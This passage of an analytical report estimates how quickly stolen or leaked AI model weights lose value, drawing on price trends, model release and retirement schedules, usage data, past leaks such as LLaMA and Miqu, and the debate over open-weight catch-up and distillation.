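| Estimate | What fell in price | Yearly fall | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fixed benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 5.2 to 3.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Highest band of scores | 31-fold | 2.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Lowest band of scores | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
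| Epoch AI, 2025 | Fixed score, per token | 9- to 900-fold | 3.8 to 1.2 months |
| Roodman and Bye | Fixed score, cheapest method | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| Zhu | Fixed capability, per token, whole market | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Du | List prices, cheapest tier | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Du | List prices, middle tier | 1.6-fold | 19 months |

A 5- to 10-fold fall in price is the most reasonable planning figure for a thief choosing between a stolen copy and paid access. It is based on the full cost of a task using the cheapest models, and it leaves out the extreme estimates, which rest on only a few months of data.

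Prices fall unevenly, though. February and September 2025 account for half of the total decline in Zhu's index, because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February and GPT-5 mini and nano in September. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. A thief's saving is therefore likely to last a few months and then drop sharply when a cheap new model comes out, which is closer to the sudden pattern of loss than to the steady one.

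### Prices in the second half of 2026

Price cuts continued to come from new models after July. Among the 203 models for which Zhu had prices in both July and August, the median change was zero. *AI agents*, a list of articles compiled by the start-up network eChai Ventures, summarises two examples of cheaper new models. In September, OpenAI said that its new GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. In October, Anthropic introduced Claude Haiku 5.5, which was about 75 per cent cheaper to run than Haiku 4.5 from a year earlier.

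With a 30 per cent margin, running GPT-6 Astra would cost 70 per cent of its list price. Someone who stole it to save money would then pay three and a half times as much as a customer of Sol for nearly the same quality.

*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, published in August by the scientific software company CatalystNeuro, used Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task. It found that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and concluded that the fall was speeding up. That conflicts with Zhu's index, which was flat in the first half of 2026, but the two measure different things, and cost per task can fall while the price per token stays the same.

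Open-weight models remained much cheaper than closed ones. In November, The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on the marketplace OpenRouter, found median prices per million tokens of $0.35 for open-weight models and $1.98 for closed ones. The ratio had not clearly changed since 2023. The comparison does not adjust for quality, so some of the difference exists because closed models are better. But a would-be thief who needs only an ordinary model can already get one for very little money.

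### What the government evaluations cost

The tests by AISI and CAISI compare the costs of closed and open-weight models that performed similarly. AISI calculated the average cost of the short hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed model's cost relative to open-weight |
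|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | 45 times |
| Short tasks | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 times |
| Long attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 | 71 times |
| Long attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 times |

GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6. If prices fall tenfold a year, they fall 2.2-fold in four months, so this pair fits the general trend. V4 Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5, and the price fell 45-fold, while the trend predicts a 2.6-fold fall. A single release can therefore lower the price of a thief's alternatives far more than the average rate suggests.

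The costs of the long attacks are harder to compare because they are for the same number of tokens, not the same results. V4 Pro's $1.19 attack didn't get as far as Opus 4.5's. AISI calculated all the costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers, and it warns that actual computing costs may differ.

A run of 100 million tokens can cost so little because cached input is cheap. A model working on a long task rereads its earlier work at every step, and this repeated input can be cached. According to CAISI, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens for fresh input and $0.0145 for cached input, 120 times less. A thief would need software that reuses earlier work as efficiently to achieve similar costs.

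CAISI's own comparison is much less favourable to V4 Pro because it was made against a cheap closed model. CAISI looked for an American model that was not significantly worse or more expensive per token, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. As with AISI's short tasks, CAISI counted only questions that both models answered correctly.

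Together, the two evaluations suggest that a small closed model can compete with open-weight models on price, while an older flagship can't. A thief with the weights of an older flagship would have to compete with both. Anthropic charged $12.50 for an Opus 4.5 task, but another model does the same task for $0.28, so the theft would save money only if the thief could run Opus 4.5 for less than $0.28 a task.

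### An illustrative case: an old copy against a new rental

A thief with a free copy of a model can end up paying more to use it than a customer would. As an invented example, suppose the stolen model runs on 12 rented chips at $3 an hour each, or $36 an hour, and together they produce 2,500 tokens a second, or 9 million an hour. A million tokens then cost the thief $4 if the chips are always busy and $8 if they are busy half the time. In the second case, the thief pays more than a customer who can buy a million tokens for less than $8.

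At the time of the theft, the developer charges $10 for a given amount of work. The market price of that work then falls fivefold each year as better and cheaper models come out.

| Months after the theft | Market price | Thief's saving, chips always busy | Thief's saving, chips half busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $6.69 | $2.69 | −$1.31 |
| 6 | $4.47 | $0.47 | −$3.53 |
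| 9 | $2.99 | −$1.01 | −$5.01 |
| 12 | $2.00 | −$2.00 | −$6.00 |

If the chips stay busy, running the stolen model is cheaper than renting for the first 6.8 months. After a year, it costs twice as much as renting a newer model that does the same work. If the chips are idle half the time, the saving ends after 1.7 months, so a thief who needed two months to set up the model would never save anything.

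The total saving is also modest. Chips running day and night would produce about 6.6 billion tokens a month. A thief who started at once would save roughly $114,000 before the price fell below the thief's costs. A two-month delay would reduce the saving to about $52,000, even if the thief rented no chips while waiting.

Cheaper chips would make the saving from owning the weights last longer, but not by enough to change the result. If chip rents fell by 30 per cent a year, the saving would last 8.8 months instead of 6.8. If the market price fell tenfold a year and rents stayed the same, it would last 4.8 months.

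A thief can benefit from some of the progress that makes other models cheaper. New chips and better serving software can run old weights faster. But much of the progress comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones, and from models that reach an answer with less reasoning. To benefit from those, the thief would have to retrain or replace the stolen model.

### Thieves who would never pay for access

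Price cuts on closed models matter little to a thief who needs a private copy without safeguards. Once an open-weight model has caught up with the stolen one, that thief only needs to compare their running costs.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms bring a threefold gain each year. If all of it came from more efficient models, a new model could do the same work as a year-old one with roughly a third of the computation. The real advantage is smaller, because some of the gain comes from serving software that would speed up the old model too. But even a twofold advantage would let a thief with a limited supply of chips run twice as many copies of the newer model, which could matter more than the money saved.

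## What happens to older and leaked models when better ones appear

The measured lags and price falls imply that a model should lose most of its value within a year, and often much sooner. We can check this against how long developers keep old models running, when customers leave them, and, in the few cases where weights have leaked, how long outsiders go on using them.

### How soon a successor arrives

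OpenAI released a new flagship model every 67 days on average between August 2025 and November 2026, based on dates from endoflife.date, a volunteer-maintained list of product lifetimes. Anthropic averaged 58 days, based mostly on its *Model deprecations* schedule, which appears to guarantee each current model for one year from its release. Google averaged 161 days, based on its release notes and the Google Cloud schedule.

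| Developer | Flagships in order | Days between releases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol, 6 Astra, 6.2 Astra | 97, 29, 84, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 67 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 69 | 58 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 4 Argon | 154, 93, 236 | 161 |

These averages depend on a judgement about which models count as flagships. If GPT-5.1 counts only as an update to GPT-5, OpenAI's average rises to 78 days. Following Anthropic's Opus line through to Opus 5.5, instead of switching to Fable, gives an average of 60 days. Google's average probably understates its pace, because its smaller Flash models kept improving during the long wait for Gemini 4 Argon. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days later. By 8 October, it was automatically redirecting requests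 for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

A model can lose the lead to a competitor before its own developer replaces it. Epoch AI's September data include 13 record-setting closed models over about 21 months, so a record stood for seven to eight weeks on average. Earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each stayed on top for roughly a year, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of which models businesses buy.

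This hurts a thief who needs to stay ahead of competitors. In the earlier example of the trading firm, a successor came out four months after release, but two months would have been more realistic in 2026. Restricted models don't last longer. Mythos 5 came out 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic marked the older model as deprecated, meaning no longer recommended, at the same time. A thief who took Mythos Preview the day it was announced and spent two months setting it up would have started using it at about the time that Anthropic's chosen partners moved on to a better model.

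Each new version is usually a small improvement, though. GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, a gain spread over four releases between August 2025 and April 2026. That is about 2 points per release, barely more than the margin of error on a single model's score. A thief with a two-month-old model is therefore slightly behind, and the gap grows over several releases.

An older model falls further behind as better ones appear. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it ranked first of the 136 models Epoch AI tracked. A later version of Epoch's *GPT-5* page ranks it 71st of 242, with a score of 150 against a best of 173. This fall in rank makes no difference for a task that needs only a fixed level of capability.

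### When developers switch old models off

Developers keep old models available long after replacing them. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5's shutdown for 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release and a year after GPT-5.2 came out. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 exactly a year after releasing it.

| Model | Days until the next flagship | Days until shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93 | 111 |
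| Claude Opus 4.1 | 111 | 365 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 424 (scheduled) |
| GPT-5 | 97 | 491 (scheduled) |
| GPT-5.1 | 29 | 505 (scheduled) |

Gemini 3 Pro is the exception because Google offered it only as a preview, which developers can withdraw at short notice. Google closed it to API customers in March 2026, six weeks before Kimi K2.6 became the first open-weight model to reach roughly its level. During those weeks, a thief with a copy would have had a model that those customers could no longer use. The customers had little reason to mind, since Google redirected their requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

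Developers have been retiring models sooner. GPT-4 was available through OpenAI's API for 43 months, from March 2023 to October 2026. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available for about 22 months, but its models from 2025 have lasted 12 to 14 months.

A model may still have customers when its developer shuts it down. Anthropic says it shuts down old models to make room for new releases. A chip can't serve an old model and a new one at the same time, so the developer has to retire the old model once the new one is a better use of the chip.

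The way developers retire models also suggests that some demand for older ones remains. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date. In September 2026, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was 15 months old, Google closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users but kept serving previous users, partly to preserve enough capacity for what it called legacy workflows. After just under six months, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex, its coding tool, for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account, but kept the model on the API, according to its release notes.

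Some of this loyalty has little to do with benchmark scores. VentureBeat called GPT-4o a fan favourite when it reported that developers had about three months to move off one version of it. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model has costs for users who value it. A thief probably wouldn't steal a model out of affection, but might well build software around it and find it tedious to replace.

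OpenAI is also withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning, which some would-be thieves could have used instead of stealing a model. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs by themselves. Existing fine-tuned models will shut down when their base model does. Someone who wants a retrained OpenAI model will then have fewer lawful ways to get one, so their best alternative to theft could briefly get worse. An open-weight model that they can retrain freely would limit the effect.

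### What GPT-5 earned before its replacement

Epoch AI used public reports of OpenAI's finances to estimate whether GPT-5 paid for its development. It counted GPT-5.1 as part of the same model, which gave GPT-5 just over four months as the flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for individual models, so Epoch counted revenue from everything the company sold in that period.

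During GPT-5's four-month run, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on computing to serve paying and free users, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At $500 million a month in gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn that back.

The $5 billion roughly estimates what GPT-5 cost. Epoch counted spending from after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the figure leaves out earlier work that GPT-5 relied on but includes work that later models would use. The revenue attributed to GPT-5 is too high, because some of it came from people using GPT-4o and other older models. Counting a longer development period or removing the older models' revenue would make the shortfall larger, while crediting GPT-5 with its contribution to later models would make it smaller.

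Epoch thinks Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. It compares frontier models to infrastructure that depreciates quickly, so a company has to earn its money from a model before a better one arrives. It also expects that some later models may stay relevant for longer, partly because business contracts are harder to break than consumer habits.

A thief never spent the $5 billion, so doesn't need to earn it back. But a thief who hoped to sell access would have had the same few months to do it, and would have had other costs. Once Epoch subtracted OpenAI's staff, marketing and office costs, the $2 billion fell to roughly zero. OpenAI could accept this because its customers would stay for GPT-5.2, but a thief would have had no newer model to offer.

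### How quickly customers leave

OpenAI's revenue is a poor measure of how fast GPT-5 lost customers, because people who moved to a newer OpenAI model still paid OpenAI. Monthly revenue rose from just over $1 billion in July 2025 to about $1.7 billion in December, even as GPT-5 aged.

Demirer and colleagues tracked individual models using daily counts of the tokens each one processed on the OpenRouter marketplace. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology companies, so the researchers also used Microsoft's records of which models firms used on its cloud service, Azure, which probably has more established customers.

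Turnover among the most used models on OpenRouter was very fast in 2025. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60 per cent of all tokens that month, up from about 30 per cent in September. None of them had been released by February. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came out that February and became one of the most used models of early 2025, had a negligible share by the end of the year.

The researchers compared usage in the 20 days before and after several launches to find out where each new model's users came from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of other companies' models hardly changed. On Azure, the share of firms using the most popular older models dropped steeply as soon as GPT-4o arrived in May 2024. Fradkin's earlier solo analysis, *Demand for LLMs*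 (2025), found that adoption of a new model levels off within weeks.

Some launches do little harm to older models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not at the frontier, and the researchers saw total use grow without much loss elsewhere. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which some coding tools offered free, won a large share of use within a week, while use of its main competitors continued as before. These comparisons are not experiments, so other events in the same weeks could have affected the results.

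The speed at which customers leave older models probably overstates how fast a stolen model loses value. Anthropic sold Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, at almost the same price, and a customer could often switch by changing the model's name in a program. A thief who needs a private copy can't switch that way, so the stolen copy stays useful until an open-weight model catches up.

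Some customers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, even though switching was easy. Use of the older model fell but remained substantial. The prices were nearly the same, so saving money can't explain this. Demirer and colleagues take it as a sign that models differ in ways that benchmarks don't measure. Some customers may also not have tested the new model yet. The data cover only twenty days after the launch, which is too short to tell whether customers had a lasting preference for the older model or were slow to switch.

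Most use of AI doesn't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues put models' scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on a scale from 0 to 1 and weighted them by how much people used each model. In December 2025 the best available model scored more than 0.7, but the median token came from a model that scored 0.44, and 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The average score, weighted by use, was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Programmers switched from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 as soon as each came out, while some people using models for trivia or marketing still used older versions of their favourite model. This fits the distinction between uses that need an edge and uses that need a fixed level of capability.

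Customers' reluctance to use open-weight models is harder to explain. At the same score on the index, these models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones, yet their share of tokens on OpenRouter reached only 45 per cent in August 2025 and fell back to 25 per cent by December. If models with the same score were equally good, far more customers should have switched.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The index may miss real differences in ability, in which case a stolen closed model would keep some advantage after an open-weight model had matched its score. Or customers may care about a company's reputation, privacy rules and support, none of which comes with stolen weights. The usage data isn't enough to tell which matters more, but the longer lags on unpublished tests lend some support to the first explanation.

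### Three leaks

Leaked weights are a closer comparison to stolen ones, because their users have no contract with the developer and get no support or upgrades from it. In three well-known cases, outsiders built on leaked weights until a better model was available for free.

| Leaked model | Leak | Main free replacement | Time until replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | New anime models based on Stable Diffusion XL, around January 2024 | About 15 months |
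| Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 4.5 months |
| Mistral's "Miqu" | January 2024 | Llama 3 70B, April 2024 | 2.6 months |

NovelAI, a small company that sells access to story-writing and image-making models, launched an anime image generator in early October 2022. It had built the generator by further training the free model Stable Diffusion on a large collection of labelled drawings. Within days, an intruder broke into the company's code repositories, and the software and weights were soon circulating on file-sharing networks.

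Hobbyists were running the model on their home computers almost immediately. They also merged it with other versions of Stable Diffusion, which can be as simple as averaging the corresponding weights of two models. One such mixture, Anything V3, appeared in November 2022 and became a starting point for many more. People who downloaded these mixtures often didn't know that part of them came from a stolen model.

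Mixtures of this kind remained common in anime image-making throughout 2023. They gradually lost ground after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion XL, a larger free model, that July. The new model wasn't especially good at anime until hobbyists retrained it, and strong anime versions such as Animagine XL 3.0 and Pony Diffusion V6 XL arrived around January 2024. NovelAI didn't release its own next image model until autumn 2023. The leaked weights therefore kept their value for over a year in a specialised field where neither the original developer nor its free competitors moved quickly.

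Meta announced its LLaMA language models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, without any break-in, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. But GPT-3 was almost three years old, and OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak, so LLaMA was never close to the frontier while it circulated.

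On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. A few days later, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and another academic group released the chatbot Vicuna at the end of the month. Universities could get the weights lawfully, so not all of this work depended on the leak. The leak mattered most to hobbyists and small companies, who had no lawful access.

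By June, a separate group had trained OpenLLaMA, an imitation that anyone could use commercially. On 18 July, 137 days after the leak, the leaked model's developer, Meta, released Llama 2, a better model that was free for research and most commercial uses. That left almost no reason to use the leaked files.

Miqu lasted an even shorter time. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model under that name to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral sold only through its API. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model built by further training Meta's Llama 2.

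The leaked files were compressed copies, with each weight stored less precisely to save memory. Hobbyists converted them back into a format they could train and merge, but couldn't recover the lost precision. Miqu was among the best models people could run at home until 18 April, when Meta released Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size. Some people who used it for fiction preferred versions such as Midnight Miqu for months afterwards. Like the customers who stayed with Claude 3.7, they valued something general benchmarks don't measure well.

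Mensch said that Mistral finished the main training of Miqu on 27 September 2023, the day it released Mistral 7B. Someone who had taken Miqu that day would have had it for nearly seven months before Llama 3 came out, compared with the eleven weeks the public had after the leak.

In all three cases people were using the weights within days, much faster than the two-month start-up delay in the earlier examples. But these were small models that ran on a few chips at most, and thousands of volunteers shared what they worked out. A thief with a secret copy of a frontier model would need far more hardware and would have to solve every problem alone.

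Secrecy would also change what the model is worth. Everyone could download LLaMA, so having it gave nobody an advantage over competitors. A thief who kept a model secret might gain an advantage and keep it until the next release. But publicly leaked models improve over time in ways secret copies don't, because other people write better software for them and publish retrained versions. The leaks are better evidence about uses that need a fixed level of ability than about uses that depend on being ahead of competitors, and even for the former the evidence is limited because most of the leaked models were well behind the best of their time.

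### Thefts in 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public theft of model weights as of December 2025. This presumably applies only to leading general-purpose models, since NovelAI's weights had already been stolen. The closest thing to a new case since then is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers.

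Fireworks noticed on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. On 24 October, intruders who had broken into one of its cloud suppliers reached the company's development machines and ran their own programs on them. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a well-known criminal group seeking money carried out the first attack, and that the losses included billing records, datasets and other AI-related data.

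The intruders reached some customers' model weights, among other data. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes the weights as incomplete, while *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes them as unfinished. The difference matters because a file with missing weights may not run at all, whereas a model whose training isn't finished may work quite well. Neither account mentions a frontier developer's model.

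In its first notice, Fireworks said it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. It corrected this a month later, after the second break-in and an outside investigation. If a stolen model is valuable only briefly, most of that time could pass before the victim knows what was taken, so the absence of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened.

Both 林 and 杨 connect the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal a company's credentials for using AI models and resell the access. The intruders don't seem to have been after the weights. 林 cites research by Google and its security firm Mandiant that found victims can lose up to $100,000 in a day, and that some organisations have lost $1 million in total. For a criminal who only wants cheap AI, stolen access has clear advantages over stolen weights, because the victim pays for the chips and the criminal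 can often use the developer's better models as they are released, at least until someone notices the charges.

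## Whether open-weight models will keep catching up

How long a model stolen today stays valuable depends on how long open-weight models will take to match it. The lags measured in 2026 ranged from about two months to eight, but they are a good forecast only if whatever let open-weight developers keep up continues to work. Most of these developers have far less computing power than the companies they are chasing.

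### How new methods spread

Cloutier and colleagues describe catching up as a cycle. One laboratory finds a new way to improve models and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and copy it. On the researchers' composite score, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which started one of these cycles, and about five to six months to catch up in the next. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle. Another halving would bring it to two or three months, but three cycles are limited evidence for a trend, especially since the researchers chose the model that started each one.

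They also consider whether the lag looks short only because closed developers now spend longer on safety tests before release. If Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, Anthropic waited about 114 days before releasing Fable 5. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4, so longer testing can't explain the trend. Testing time also makes little difference to a thief who takes a model as soon as its training ends. If the developer releases the model a month earlier, the head start h is a month shorter and the lag L is a month longer, so h + L stays the same.

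Copying can be quick even when the original developer says little. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team knew only the outline of its design, but within seven months built a program that scored about 80 per cent on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. Copies can also take less computation to train. Epoch's estimates suggest that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much for R1 as OpenAI used for o1, although the o1 figure is largely a guess.

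Chinese laboratories have further advantages. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models at the research institute Ai2, notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that these laboratories openly build on each other's methods, while American researchers mostly share secrets in private conversations. In August, his newsletter, Interconnects, reported that American data companies were selling Chinese developers training environments, which are practice tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Such environments matter because all of GLM-5.3's improvement came from further training of an existing base model. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that the laboratories also compete hard on price as their models grow.

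### A tenfold shortage of computing power

Ho doubts that copying can make up for the difference in resources. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Most of a laboratory's computing goes on experiments, so laboratories with less of it can try fewer ideas. Some methods also save more computation in larger training runs, which helps the richest laboratories most. Richer laboratories can copy too, since OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can study OpenAI's products.

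Ho also argues that a developer who understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The lag between models can be shorter than that, because developers start training before a rival's release and can improve a base model they already have. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at release.

The shortage could get worse. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold Chinese developers back. Ho quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Laboratories with more chips can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research, an advantage Ho expects to grow over the next few years. But Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, and China may eventually catch up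 in chipmaking.

Lambert is surprised that such a large difference in resources hasn't already produced a growing gap. He suggests that returns to computation may diminish, so that each equal step in performance takes several times as much computation as the last.

### The distillation dispute

American companies and officials offer another explanation, that Chinese developers distil American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*).

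In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. In its letter, the company claimed that distillation was helping China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation to make smaller models and that the accusation was meant to hold China back.

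Governments then joined the dispute. In July, Beijing accused American firms of training on Chinese models, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other American agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless the next day. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique developers use everywhere, including in the United States, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

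Counts of accounts and exchanges are evidence that someone collected a lot of data, but they don't show how much the data improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that Anthropic's figures don't measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

### How much distillation helps

Ho estimates that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computation, but calls the evidence patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models, the saving was several-fold on a science test but over a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

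The amount of data isn't a serious obstacle. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. MiniMax's alleged 10 million or more exchanges with Claude could have supplied 100 billion, assuming 10,000 tokens each. The student model's size is more of a constraint. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9.

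Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. A developer can't copy the tasks, or the systems for running them at scale, from another model's answers. A small piece of evidence on the other side is that ByteDance's founder reportedly forbade researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). He must have thought distillation would help, but we can't tell from this how much.

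GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits even though few outsiders could use Mythos Preview. A developer seems able to approach a model's abilities without using its outputs. The evidence is imperfect because outsiders could learn from GPT-5.5 and, from June, Fable 5.

A rough calculation can show what is at stake. Suppose a model's ability depends only on its effective computation, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Let g be the open-weight developer's shortage of computing power and s the saving from distillation. If budgets grow by a factor of b each year and methods improve by a factor of a, then

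lag in months = 12 × ln(g / s) / ln(a × b)

The table uses 3 for a, which is roughly the factor by which better algorithms cut running costs each year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The value of 4 for b is an assumption.

| Shortage of computing power | No distillation | Threefold saving | Fivefold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 8 months | 2 months | 0 months |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 6 months | 3 months |
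| 30-fold | 16 months | 11 months | 9 months |

The six-month lag in the middle of the table is close to the measured lags, but different values of a and b would have changed it. The differences between the cells are more useful. The lag would grow by about five months if distillation no longer gave a threefold saving, or if the chip shortage became three times as severe. The calculation probably exaggerates both effects, because it leaves out reinforcement-learning tasks that developers can buy and assumes that laboratories differ only in computing power.

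### Customers, feedback and money

Closed developers also learn from their customers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that people who use tools such as Claude Code or Codex at work give the developer realistic tasks and signs of whether the model succeeded. He calls this the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate. The newsletter Gradient Flow describes a loop in which serious users reveal a model's failures, the developer fixes them, and the better model attracts more serious users. Open-weight developers miss much of this feedback because companies can run downloaded weights on their own servers without sending any data back.

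If Lambert is right, closed models should lead open-weight ones by more on varied, unfamiliar work than on well-known benchmarks. The tests Amazon (2026) published with its open-weight model Ergo allow a comparison, because they include private tasks from Amazon's businesses, from retail to chip design, that Amazon says it kept out of Ergo's training.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (public, software) | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
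|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 69.2 | 6.3 | 55.3 |

Both open-weight models beat the closed ones on DeepSWE, but the best closed model leads Ergo by 20 points on Amazon's private tasks, and the closed lead is even larger on the science test. Amazon had an incentive to choose tasks that favored Ergo, so the closed models' lead on them is more convincing. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat it on the private tasks, became downloadable on 4 November. Open-weight models therefore took at most 195 days to match GPT-5.5 on this work.

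Training a frontier model also costs more each year, and a developer that gives its weights away has fewer ways to earn the money back. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding difficulties as early as the second half of 2026, and their models to show the effect three to nine months later. Z.ai showed little sign of this. By August it had reportedly reached $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, largely from installing models on customers' own machines.

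### Developers that keep their best weights

Open-weight models can catch up only if someone who has trained a good enough model chooses to publish it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026, as Ho recounts, Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed and release open versions "eventually". Amazon's December comparison includes an open-weight version of Meta's Muse Spark, which scored 28.1 on the private tasks, less than half of Ergo's score. Alibaba has published most of its models since mid-2024 but kept the best ones closed. Baidu, by contrast, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's success.

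Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, so they came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview instead of 129. That was a small part of the lag, but a developer that waits for safety tests might delay release much longer if the results are bad.

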